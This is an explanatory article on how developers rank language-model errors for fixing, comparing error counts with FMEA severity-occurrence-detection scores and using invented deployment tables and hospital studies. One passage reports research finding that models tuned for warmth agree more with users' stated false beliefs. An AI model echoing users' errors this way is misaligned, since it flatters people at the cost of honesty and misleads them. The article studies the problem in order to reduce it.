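# How to decide which language-model failures to fix first

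## Three kinds of error and the three quantities used to rank them

Language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in their training text. People use them to answer medical questions, summarise documents and draft legal briefs, and some of their output is false. Developers usually know of more kinds of false answer than they have time to fix, so they need a rule for choosing which to fix first.

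Engineers first met this problem in hardware. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing the ways a system can fail and rating each one. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to the American Society for Quality's reference page *FMEA*. Teams rank failures by how serious the consequences are, how often they happen and how easily someone can detect them. The classic FMEA rule rates each of these and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN). A simpler rule is to start with the most common kind of error. A developer could also start with the most severe kind, however rare, or with the kind that has the highest expected loss, which is the error rate times the share of errors that go uncaught times the average loss from an uncaught error.

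All of these rules need a list of distinct errors. That list is hard to draw up, partly because researchers use the same words for different things.

### Mode, cause and effect

An FMEA lists failure modes, which are the distinct ways a system goes wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) separates the failure mode from the failure cause and the failure effect. The cause is the underlying process or defect that starts the failure, and the effect is what the failure does to the operation of a part or of the whole system. The standard excludes software, so applying its terms to language models is an analogy.

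A recent court case shows that the analogy works. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, asked ChatGPT to summarise a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. The brief he then filed contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. In September 2026 the state's highest court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

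The failure mode here is invented testimony. Its effects include a false court filing and the lawyer's punishment. Nobody has established the cause, which lies somewhere in how the model summarized a long transcript. Aarons's failure to check the brief explains why the error got through, and FMEA treats that separately, under detection. A developer who listed "invented testimony", "lawyer fined" and "model guesses when the transcript is unclear" as three problems might be counting the failure mode, effect and possible cause of a single problem.

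Which error counts as the failure mode also depends on the part of the system someone is studying. Quality Digest, a trade publication, describes the "failure chain" in the car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook, which places the mode at the level under study, the effect one level up and the cause one level down. Suppose a search engine misses the right document and a language model then gives a wrong answer. The missed document is the failure mode for the team that runs the search engine, but a cause for the team that reviews answers.

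### Fabrication and misconception echoing

Fabrication is invented content stated as fact, such as a court case or reference that does not exist. The New Mexico witnesses are one example. Damien Charlotin's public database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) reported that the database held 1,398 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October.

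Charlotin labels "fabricated" cases, "false quotes" and "misrepresented" cases separately, and the labels help show which errors count as inventions. A false quotation from a real judgment is still an invention. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a classification of model errors, also counts both invented entities and invented claims about real entities as fabrication. Misstating what a real judgment decided is a different kind of error. Anyone who looks up the case will find it, and will have to read it to discover the error.

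"Hallucination" and "confabulation" are more familiar words than "fabrication", but they are poor substitutes for it. Researchers apply "hallucination" to almost any false output. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They use "confabulation" only for a confident wrong answer that persists however the question is phrased. By that definition, a wrong date can be a confabulation, and an invented court case is not one if the model answers correctly under some other wording of the question.

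Misconception echoing is the repetition of a false belief that is common in training text or that the user has just asserted. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the standard early work on it, contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. When asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those scores are out of date, but the explanation still matters. Training a model to imitate human text rewards reproducing popular errors, and a bigger model may imitate them better.

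The user can also supply the false belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models made more errors when a question included a wrong opinion, such as a suggestion that the capital of France is London. The increase was larger in models tuned to sound warm, which made 11 percentage points more errors than the original models when users stated false beliefs. *When helpfulness backfires* examines a related cause in medicine, where too much emphasis on being helpful can lead a model to produce false information. A developer who finds misconceptions in a log of answers therefore has to ask where they came from, because better training text may remove a folk belief about coughing but will do little for a model that agrees with whatever the user says.

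### Recall errors and search errors

A retrieval error occurs when a system produces a real fact or passage, but the wrong one, so an answer can be wrong even if everything it mentions is real. The term covers two failures in different parts of the system.

In a recall error, the model draws the wrong fact from what it learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, and a model that names another real band has made a recall error. The model may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to reach it from this question (a lost key).

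To distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall, Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They showed each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether the model could complete it or answer a question about it. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. More training data is the natural fix when a model has not stored a fact. When it has stored the fact but cannot recall it, further training in how to use stored facts, or more reasoning before the answer, is a better candidate.

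Kim and colleagues use a diagnosis that takes less work, rephrasing the question about ten times. If any version brings out the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible and expect changes to the prompt to help. If none does, the model probably needs outside information or retraining. The test is generous because one right answer is enough to pass. Among the questions that passed, the median share of rephrasings answered correctly was only 17% with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model, so some of the passes may be lucky guesses.

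In a search error, the system fetches a wrong, outdated or incomplete document, or misses the right one. This can happen only in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a document collection and passes what it finds to a model, which writes the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system and sorted its mistakes by the stage that caused them. One question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. The search found the passage with Price's eight-year sentence, but a later step ranked it too low to pass on to the model. The model named Torres, with four years, and noted that Price's sentence was missing.

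A more cautious model might have declined to answer, but no amount of training on general knowledge would have supplied the sentence, because it was in a document the model never received. Leung and colleagues recommend tuning the ranking step on documents from the same field to repair failures at this stage. For other search failures, they suggest rewriting the query or combining keyword search with search by meaning.

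The terms used in published papers obscure this difference. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) uses "retrieval" for wrong facts that models gave without any documents, which are recall errors. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) uses "retriever error" when a sound query fails to bring back the evidence and "search error" when faulty reasoning sends the search in the wrong direction. Both are search errors in the broader sense. A team that buys a better search engine after reading about a high rate of "retrieval errors" may be replacing a part that didn't cause them.

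The categories also overlap. Leung and colleagues point out that when the search misses a passage, a model may invent something to fill the gap, so the user sees a fabrication caused by a failed search. It makes sense to classify such an answer by its content and record the cause alongside, since the fix may well belong in the search engine.

### Severity, occurrence and detection

Severity (S) is how bad the consequence is if the error takes effect. ASQ describes a scale from 1, insignificant, to 10, catastrophic, and tells teams to record only the highest rating when a failure has several effects. The Department of Defense standard also bases severity on the worst potential consequence. Expected loss instead uses the average harm, which can be much lower. For example, the claim that coughing stops a heart attack is harmless to most readers but could kill someone having one.

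Occurrence (O) is how often the error happens in a given deployment. Measuring it requires deciding whether to count errors or the responses that contain them. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a study of errors by an Arabic language model, labels stretches of text because one response can contain several errors, such as a wrong name and an invented source. Contradictions of known facts made up 58.9% of the labelled stretches and fabrications 11.1%. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how many answers out of 10,000 contain a fabrication.

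The detection rating (D) is how likely the error is to escape notice before it does harm. A higher rating means the error is harder to detect. In O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a failure that people always detect gets a 1 and one they never detect gets a 10. The corresponding measurement is the share of errors that go uncaught. Confident wrong answers are harder to detect, and Kim and colleagues regard them as more dangerous than openly uncertain ones because they give the reader no cue to check.

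These ratings apply to a deployment, which is the model together with its users, documents, tools and checks in one particular use. They can't be attached to the model alone the way a benchmark score is.

Severity depends most clearly on where the model is used. Had ChatGPT invented the same witnesses in a law student's practice exercise, the student might have lost some marks. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* rates severity by how the failure affects the customer, and a model's customers differ from one use to another. ASQ accordingly lists using an existing product in a new way as an occasion for FMEA.

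Occurrence depends on who the users are. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* reports moderate scores for correcting misinformation in a test with neutrally worded questions. Hesitant people tend to state what they already believe, so these scores may be an upper bound, according to the study. This is an inference about real users, but the experiment with added false opinions supports it.

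Detection depends on what happens to an answer after the model produces it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) contrasts a fabrication in a chat window, where a person can at least see it, with one in an automated workflow, where other programs act on it and nothing signals an error. Detection also depends on the quality of the checker. The error detector that Xu and colleagues built often passed recall errors as correct, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge to recognise them. A specialist would be more likely to catch the same errors, so their detection rating would be lower.

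Switching models can change how often every kind of error occurs. A benchmark gives a reasonable first guess at the size of that change, but it can't show how much harm an error does or how likely someone is to catch it.

### An invented example

The two deployments and all the figures in this table are fictional. In the public health chat, anyone can ask questions of a model that has no document collection to search. In the staff document assistant, employees ask about their organisation's documents, and software checks the citations in each answer.

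| Deployment | Kind of error | Errors per 10,000 answers | Share uncaught | Cost of an uncaught error (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public health chat | Fabrication | 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Public health chat | Misconception echoing | 120 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Public health chat | Recall error | 300 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Staff document assistant | Fabrication | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Staff document assistant | Misconception echoing | 30 | 0.9 | 10 |
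| Staff document assistant | Search error | 400 | 0.6 | 20 |

The share of fabrications that go uncaught is low in the staff assistant because of the citation checks. Those checks don't catch misconceptions, which need no citation, so the uncaught share of misconceptions stays at 0.9 in both places. A search error costs more than a recall error, assuming employees act on what the assistant tells them about their organisation's rules. Each cost is an average, and real errors of one kind would range from harmless to very costly. Even when every number is known, the four ranking rules do not all put the same error first.

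## The case for fixing the most frequent failure first

The simplest of the four rules is to count the errors of each kind and start with the most common. Most of its supporters build products, and they like counts because anyone can check them. A team doesn't have to agree on how many wrong dates are as bad as one invented court case. After a repair, the team can count again to see whether the number fell. And if one repair can eliminate one kind of error, fixing the most common kind removes the most errors.

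The method comes from Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a guide to running machine-learning projects. In Ng's running example, an engineer wants to spend a month adding software to stop a cat-recognition app from mistaking dogs for cats. Ng would first collect 100 pictures that the app got wrong and count how many show dogs. Suppose the app is 90% accurate. If 5 of the 100 pictures show dogs, even a perfect fix would raise accuracy only to 90.5%. If 50 do, a perfect fix could raise it to 95%. At a minute per picture, the count takes under two hours and could save a month of work.

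Fixing one category of errors can raise accuracy by at most the error rate times that category's share of errors. Ng calls this share a "ceiling" because most repairs fix only part of a category.

### Counting errors by hand

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a version for language-model products, which they also teach in a course. Combined with Ng's ceiling, it works like this:

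1. Collect a sample of traces. A trace is the full record of an interaction, including the user's messages, the model's answers and any searches it ran along the way.
2. Read the traces and write a free-form note on what went wrong in each. Someone who knows the subject should do this.
3. Group similar notes into named categories.
4. Count the failures in each category.
5. Fix the largest category, then take a new sample and start again.

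Husain and Shankar recommend annotating at least 30 traces by hand before looking at an AI agent's suggestions. They suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces, and they stop when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure. A language model can help group the failures, but someone has to check its work. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT proposed a set of categories that left out "Did not invoke tool".

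The categories come from the notes, so the team writes the notes first. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. Vinay lists fifteen failure modes drawn from published research but doesn't count how often each occurs. A team that started from that list would not know which ones its own users run into.

Reviewers usually note only the first failure in a trace, because an early error often causes later ones. Under this method, if a search misses a document and the model invents something to fill the gap, the fabrication goes uncounted because the search error came first.

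Practitioners disagree about whether a failure category should reflect a cause. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), one practitioner's account, advises readers to record the behaviour they see and ignore why it happened. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language models, defines categories as groups of failures with a shared root cause. The argument for fixing the largest category first works better with Langfuse's definition, because failures that look the same can need different repairs. "Wrong fact" might be the most common behaviour, but some of those facts may be missing from the model and others may be hard for it to recall. Ng says the most helpful categories are ones the team has some idea how to improve, which is a sensible compromise.

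Ng also allows for fixing a smaller category first. In one of his tallies, 8% of the app's mistakes involve dogs, 43% involve lions and other great cats, and 61% involve blurry pictures. (The total exceeds 100% because a picture of a lion can be blurry.) He would work on either great cats or blurry pictures, depending on how much progress he expected and how much work each would take. He writes that error analysis "does not produce a rigid mathematical formula" for setting priorities.

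Step 5 uses a new sample because each repair changes the remaining failures' shares of the errors. In Ng's example, pictures that a person mislabelled account for 6% of the apparent errors when the app is 90% accurate, but 30% once other repairs have raised accuracy to 98%. A new sample also guards against a team tuning its system to the examples it has already studied.

### Automated counting with ErrorMap

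Reading traces takes time, so Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to do it. Their method, ErrorMap, gives the model each wrong answer along with the question, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The model identifies what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and gives the first major error a short label. It then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories batch by batch, and assigns each error to one. ErrorAtlas is the list of categories they built with this method.

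Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran this on about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of the wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets, and got 17 categories. The largest, at 15.6% of errors, was leaving out something the task required. For example, when asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats but didn't list the inactive ingredients. Misunderstanding the task made up 11.5% of errors, faulty logic 9.1% and factual errors only 5.7%.

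Researchers have written much more about hallucination and faulty reasoning than about omissions like this one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that omissions are common enough to deserve more attention. This is a good reason to count failures, since a team that set its priorities from the research literature would probably have started with a different failure.

The ranking is less certain. On three sets of difficult exam questions, 35% of errors were faulty logic and 8% were omissions, so the order depends heavily on what people ask. The paper's list of categories, described as being in order of prevalence, also puts faulty logic first, which contradicts the paper's own percentages. Many of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and benchmark questions are not a sample of what users ask.

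The labels also involve judgement. In an easy check, a second model was given an error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. In a harder check, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 of the resulting labels by hand, and 25% of the new labels named a different error. Counting avoids arguments about how bad an error is, but people and models can still classify the same error differently.

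A more basic problem is that ErrorAtlas's "factual error" category covers both inaccurate and fabricated information, so it combines two of the three kinds of error in this reference, recall errors and fabrications. A developer couldn't use it to decide which of the two to fix first.

ErrorMap is more convincing as a way to compare two versions of a system. Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer calculation errors and gave far fewer incomplete explanations than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. A developer who had tried to improve a model's calculation could use a comparison like this to check whether it had worked.

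### Visual perception in Humanity's First Exam

Sometimes one category of failure is so large that fixing it first looks like the obvious choice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on every one of several tries.

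Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The other categories together made up 27%, so fixing all of them would remove fewer than half as many errors as fixing visual perception. The breakdown also counts against letting the model reason for longer before it answers, because extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

The 73% is specific to this exam, though. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A service that handles only text would make none of these visual errors. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

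"Visual perception" may also be too broad a category to fix with a single repair. Rojas lists misjudged positions, directions and paths (31%) separately from miscounted objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, reports that the remaining difficulties include reading text, tracking objects and understanding space. It also found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but did worse at perceiving colour. If better counting doesn't improve colour perception, a developer should treat them as two categories, each smaller than the 73% for visual perception as a whole.

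### The rule applied to the invented example

The public health chat produces 300 recall errors, 120 cases of misconception echoing and 40 fabrications per 10,000 answers, so recall errors come first. Assuming no answer contains more than one error, the chat is 95.4% accurate. Eliminating recall errors would raise that to 98.4%, compared with 96.6% for misconception echoing and 95.8% for fabrication.

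Even a partial fix might justify starting with the most frequent failure. If reasoning before answering removed 40% of the chat's recall errors, the low end of what Calderon and colleagues found for stored facts, there would be 120 fewer errors. Eliminating misconception echoing entirely would remove the same number.

In the staff document assistant, search errors are the most frequent failure, with 400 per 10,000 answers, compared with 30 cases of misconception echoing and 10 fabrications. Eliminating search errors would raise accuracy from 95.6% to 99.6%.

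The ranking in the chat depends more on how failures are grouped. Suppose the developer splits recall errors into wrong doses, wrong dates and wrong names, with 100 of each. Misconception echoing, at 120, now comes first, although the model's answers haven't changed. The split makes sense if each kind of error needs its own repair, but if one repair would fix all three, the split makes the best option harder to see. In the staff assistant, an even three-way split would leave about 133 search errors in each group, still far more than any other type of failure.

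### Severity and rare errors

The main objection to this rule is that it treats every error as equally bad. It ranks fabrication last in both deployments, even though an uncaught fabrication costs 100 units in the invented example and an uncaught recall error costs 3. In practice, too, how often errors occur can be a poor guide to how serious their consequences are, as it was in one orthodontic audit.

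Supporters of counting reply that a team can count the failures in each category first and then add a column for severity. This order also saves the team from debating the severity of failures that its system never produces. Ng himself accounts for severity in his example of two versions of the cat app. The more accurate version occasionally lets a pornographic picture through. He considers that version unacceptable and would change the metric to penalise such pictures heavily.

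This is a good reply for errors that appear in the sample, but rare errors often don't appear. If an error occurs in a fraction *p* of traces and a team reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing no examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 traces, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 90% of the time. The table applies this formula to some errors in the invented example, treating each answer as one trace.

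| Error | Rate per 10,000 | Chance that 100 traces miss it | Chance that 1,000 traces miss it | Traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall error, public health chat | 300 | 5% | under 0.1% | about 100 |
| Fabrication, public health chat | 40 | 67% | 2% | about 750 |
| Fabrication, staff assistant | 10 | 90% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| A rarer error | 1 | 99% | 90% | about 30,000 |

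A team that read 100 traces from the staff assistant would probably see no fabrications, so it would have no fabrication category to rate for severity. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the reader recognises every error.

The familiar advice to look at 100 examples can mislead here, because Ng means 100 errors. He estimates that 10 errors are too few to judge the categories accurately, about 50 give a good sense of the main ones, and about 100 give a very good sense. An app with a 5% error rate needs about 2,000 pictures to produce 100 errors. Ng can find them easily because his pictures come with correct labels, but traces from a language model usually don't. Also, 100 traces from the public health chat would contain only four or five errors.

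In Husain and Shankar's method, after the first 30 annotations, an agent searches the remaining traces for likely examples of the failures already described, and the reviewer accepts or rejects what it finds. This collects errors efficiently but makes the counts harder to use. An agent that looks for fabrications will find more of them than a random sample would contain, so their share of the pool no longer reflects how often users encounter them. A team that wants to rank failures by frequency needs a separate random sample for the count.

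The targeted search also starts from failures that someone has already noticed. For a rare and serious error, the first example may have to come from outside the team's traces. A law firm can learn from Damien Charlotin's database that models invent court cases, and can test its own system for this. If it finds no invented cases in 1,000 ordinary traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so a count of zero isn't a good reason to rank fabrication last.

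## The case for multiplying severity, occurrence and detection

A team that uses FMEA can put a failure on its list before anyone has seen it happen. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

RPN = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failure that scores highest.

### From the criticality number to the RPN

The US military first documented FMEA formally in 1949, according to *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE. Accounts of its origin conflict. Borgovini, Pemberton and Rossi credit NASA in the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), but NASA was not founded until 1958. Barsalou (2024) points out in *75 Years of FMEAs* that Ford and Toyota were both using the method before 1977, the year in which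 other writers say Ford created it.

The Department of Defense standard of 1980, MIL-STD-1629A, ranks failures by a criticality number. For one failure mode of one part, the formula is:

*C*ₘ = *β* × *α* × *λ*ₚ × *t*

Here *λ*ₚ is the part's failure rate per hour, *t* is the number of hours it runs, *α* is the share of its failures that take this form, and *β* is the probability that such a failure causes the loss in question. Suppose a valve fails twice in a million hours, three-quarters of its failures are leaks, and one leak in ten ends the mission. On a 1,000-hour mission, the criticality number for leaks is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.00015, or 150 lost missions per million.

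Analysts handle severity separately from this formula. They sort failures into four severity categories, from minor to catastrophic, and add up a part's criticality numbers within each category. They then plot severity against criticality on a grid, and the failures that are high on both come first. Analysts also record how an operator would detect each failure, but the formula doesn't use this information.

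The formula also needs a failure rate for every part. The military had a handbook of rates for electronic parts, and analysts without a rate could choose one of five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

Car makers used ratings instead. *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) describes how Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a joint FMEA manual in 1993 and soon replaced it with a standard called SAE J1739. *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a guide from the software company PTC, traces the RPN to these standards. Unlike the criticality number, the RPN includes severity and detection, and a team can calculate it without knowing any failure rates.

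The car industry has since moved to a lookup table called Action Priority because of faults in the RPN. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* reports that radiotherapy departments still rely mainly on the RPN, which they adopted after the 2016 report TG-100. One of the few published FMEAs of a language model comes from a radiotherapy department.

### The steps of an analysis

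Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. An FMEA of this search error might go as follows. The ratings and most of the details are fictional.

1. Set the scope. The team writes down what the assistant is for, who uses it and which parts the analysis covers. Here it covers the document collection, the search engine, the model and the technician who reads the answer.
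2. Choose the team. The members should know different parts of the work, so this team has a technician, a search engineer, the person who files the manuals and someone who investigates accidents.
3. List the failure modes. The team goes through the work in order and asks how each step could go wrong. The Department of Defense standard offers prompts for this, such as a function that starts too early, works intermittently or produces degraded output. One entry reads "search returns a superseded procedure".
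4. List the causes. Someone may have left the old version in the collection, or the new version may have no date on it. The team records both, because they need different repairs.
5. List the effects. The model gives outdated instructions, the technician fits a part wrongly and the machine breaks down.
6. Record the existing controls. A supervisor inspects some of the repairs.
7. Rate the failure. The team gives it 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 6 for detection.
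8. Multiply the ratings. The RPN is 7 × 4 × 6 = 168.
9. Choose an action and someone to carry it out. The team decides to delete old versions, which removes a cause, and to show the date of each document beside the answer, which makes the error easier to catch.
10. Rate the failure again. If deleting old versions lowers the occurrence rating to 2, the RPN falls to 84. If showing the date also lowers the detection rating to 3, the RPN falls to 42. Severity stays at 7, because a technician who does follow the old procedure will do just as much damage as before.

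Teams reach a shared rating in different ways. In *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, five medical physicists, three radiation therapists and three radiation oncologists discussed each rating and took the majority's choice. In other teams, members rate separately and the results are averaged.

Raters can also consult any available records. In *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a study of how to check radiotherapy plans, the raters saw how often each kind of error appeared in a log of 210 errors from about 5,000 checks. They used these frequencies as a guide and had no formula for converting them into ratings.

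Many teams set a cut-off above which they must act. Based on its own experience, the eleven-member radiotherapy team considers an RPN below 125 low risk and one above 250 high risk. A review of hospital care for children, *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, includes studies with cut-offs of 65, 150 and 212.5, although the study that used 65 had a severity scale of only 1 to 5. The maintenance assistant's 168 would be high risk under some of these rules but not others. An RPN is more useful for comparing failures within one analysis than for judging a single failure.

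### Why multiply, and why use ratings

A false answer does harm only if the model produces it, nobody catches it and the consequences matter. If any of these conditions almost never holds, the expected harm is small, even if the other two ratings are high. Multiplication reflects this better than addition. For example, an error might be severe (rated 8 out of 10) but rare (2) and almost always caught (1). Adding the ratings gives 11 out of 30, which looks like a moderate problem. Multiplying them gives 16 out of 1,000, which better reflects the small expected harm.

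A count of errors leaves out detection. Two errors can be equally common and equally serious, but users may notice one immediately and never notice the other. A count ranks them equally, while the RPN of the hidden error can be up to ten times as high.

The case for ratings is strongest before a system has any users, when there are no errors to count but an FMEA can already begin from the design. According to the Department of Defense standard, a less detailed analysis that arrives in time to improve the design is worth more than a detailed one that comes late. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among non-probabilistic risk-management strategies for language-model systems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues also want to adapt FMEA to advanced AI, partly because historical data is so scarce, although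 they would like more risks quantified.

Listing possible failures before observing them helps with the rare errors that a small sample misses. An FMEA team that had heard about the New Mexico case could list fabrication on the first day, without finding an example in its own traces.

The method still depends on someone thinking of the failure. *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) gives the example of Takata's airbags. The inflators contained an unsuitable chemical that could explode after long exposure to heat, sending metal shards towards passengers. Nobody predicted these explosions during design. Manufacturers have recalled 67 million airbags, and reports link the defect to 26 deaths. A good FMEA might have prevented the defect, but only if someone on the team had questioned the chemical.

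An FMEA also leaves a written record, so someone who disagrees with the final order can find the rating behind it and dispute that rating. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* did its calculations in a spreadsheet so that people without technical training could audit them.

Teams can also check their guesses against data later. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) shows how to do this when a clinic checks for the same error twice. The clinic can estimate how many errors the first check misses from the ones that only the second check catches. If staff record what each check catches, the clinic can calculate the occurrence and detection ratings.

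All this takes time. Renu notes that everyone on the team has to leave other work to take part, and that raters may disagree unless the scales define each rating in numbers.

### Scores for the invented example

The table below gives such a definition for the two fictional deployments. Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. Each step up the scale doubles the rate for occurrence and the cost for severity. The detection rating is ten times the share of errors that go uncaught.

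| Rating | Occurrence: errors per 10,000 answers | Severity: average cost of an uncaught error | Detection: share uncaught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | under 6.25 | under 1.5 | 0.1 or less |
| 2 | 6.25–12.5 | 1.5–3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 12.5–25 | 3–6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 25–50 | 6–12 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 50–100 | 12–24 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 100–200 | 24–48 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 200–400 | 48–96 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 400–800 | 96–192 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 800–1,600 | 192–384 | 0.9 |
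| 10 | 1,600 or more | 384 or more | 1.0 |

In the public health chat, an uncaught fabrication causes 100 units of harm, which gives a severity rating of 8. The chat produces 40 fabrications per 10,000 answers, which gives an occurrence rating of 4. Half of them go uncaught, which gives a detection rating of 5. The RPN is 8 × 4 × 5 = 160. The same method gives the other scores.

| Deployment | Kind of error | Errors per 10,000 answers | S | O | D | RPN |
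|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public health chat | Misconception echoing | 120 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 216 |
| Public health chat | Fabrication | 40 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Public health chat | Recall error | 300 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |
| Staff document assistant | Search error | 400 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
| Staff document assistant | Misconception echoing | 30 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 144 |
| Staff document assistant | Fabrication | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

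Multiplying the three scores puts misconception echoing first in the chat. It is less than half as common as recall errors, but 90% of cases go uncaught. Recall errors, which came first by count, drop to last because they do little harm and users catch most of them. In the staff assistant, search errors come first whether failures are ranked by count or by the product of the three scores.

The ratings can also help identify what kind of repair might work. Fabrication scores 160 in the chat and 16 in the staff assistant, mostly because software checks the assistant's citations. If the same software worked equally well in the chat, the detection rating for fabrication would fall from 5 to 1 and the RPN from 160 to 32, even though the model would fabricate just as often.

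Re-rating matters because a repair can change which error ranks first. Suppose the developer trains the chat model to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs, and misconceptions fall from 120 to 30 per 10,000 answers. The occurrence rating drops from 6 to 4 and the RPN from 216 to 144. Fabrication, at 160, is now next to fix.

The order in the chat depends on the choice of scale, though. In the TG-100 scale, which *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) reproduces, a failure that escapes detection only 2% of the time gets a 5. Between 40% and 90% of the chat's errors go uncaught, so all three kinds would get ratings at or near 10. If all three got a 10, only severity and occurrence would distinguish them, and fabrication would come first with an RPN of 320, followed by misconception echoing at 240 and recall errors at 210.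 Misconception echoing leads in the table because the invented scale gives different ratings to errors that users often miss and errors that they nearly always miss.

The severity ratings also reflect each error's average effect, whereas FMEA usually rates the worst effect. In a health chat, a folk remedy, an invented study and a wrong dose could each kill someone, so a cautious team might give all three kinds of error a 10. The RPNs would then be 540 for misconception echoing, 280 for recall errors and 200 for fabrication. Misconception echoing would still rank first, but recall errors would overtake fabrication.

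### Two hospital studies of language models

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to summaries of patients' hospital stays. Eight experts from several fields read earlier research and brainstormed to draw up a list of 14 failure modes. They replaced the usual 10-point scales for severity, occurrence and detection with 5-point ones. Reviewers then applied the list to 36 discharge summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had written from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals.

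The reviewers worked independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. They reached moderate to substantial agreement on which failures were present, and good agreement on how severe and how detectable they were. Researchers often use these labels for different statistics, so the results don't show that rating a failure is easier than identifying it. The reviewers also gave the method an average of 79.2 out of 100 for usability.

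People who share a list and a scale, and have some practice, can give similar ratings, which is a useful reply to the complaint that ratings are arbitrary. But their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right. Reviewers who agree that a doctor would notice a missing allergy could all be mistaken, and finding out would require a test with doctors.

The sample is also small, with 36 summaries from only four patients. A failure that occurs in 1% of summaries has about a 70% chance of not appearing in 36 independent ones. The panel also drew on earlier research, so its list could include failures absent from the sample.

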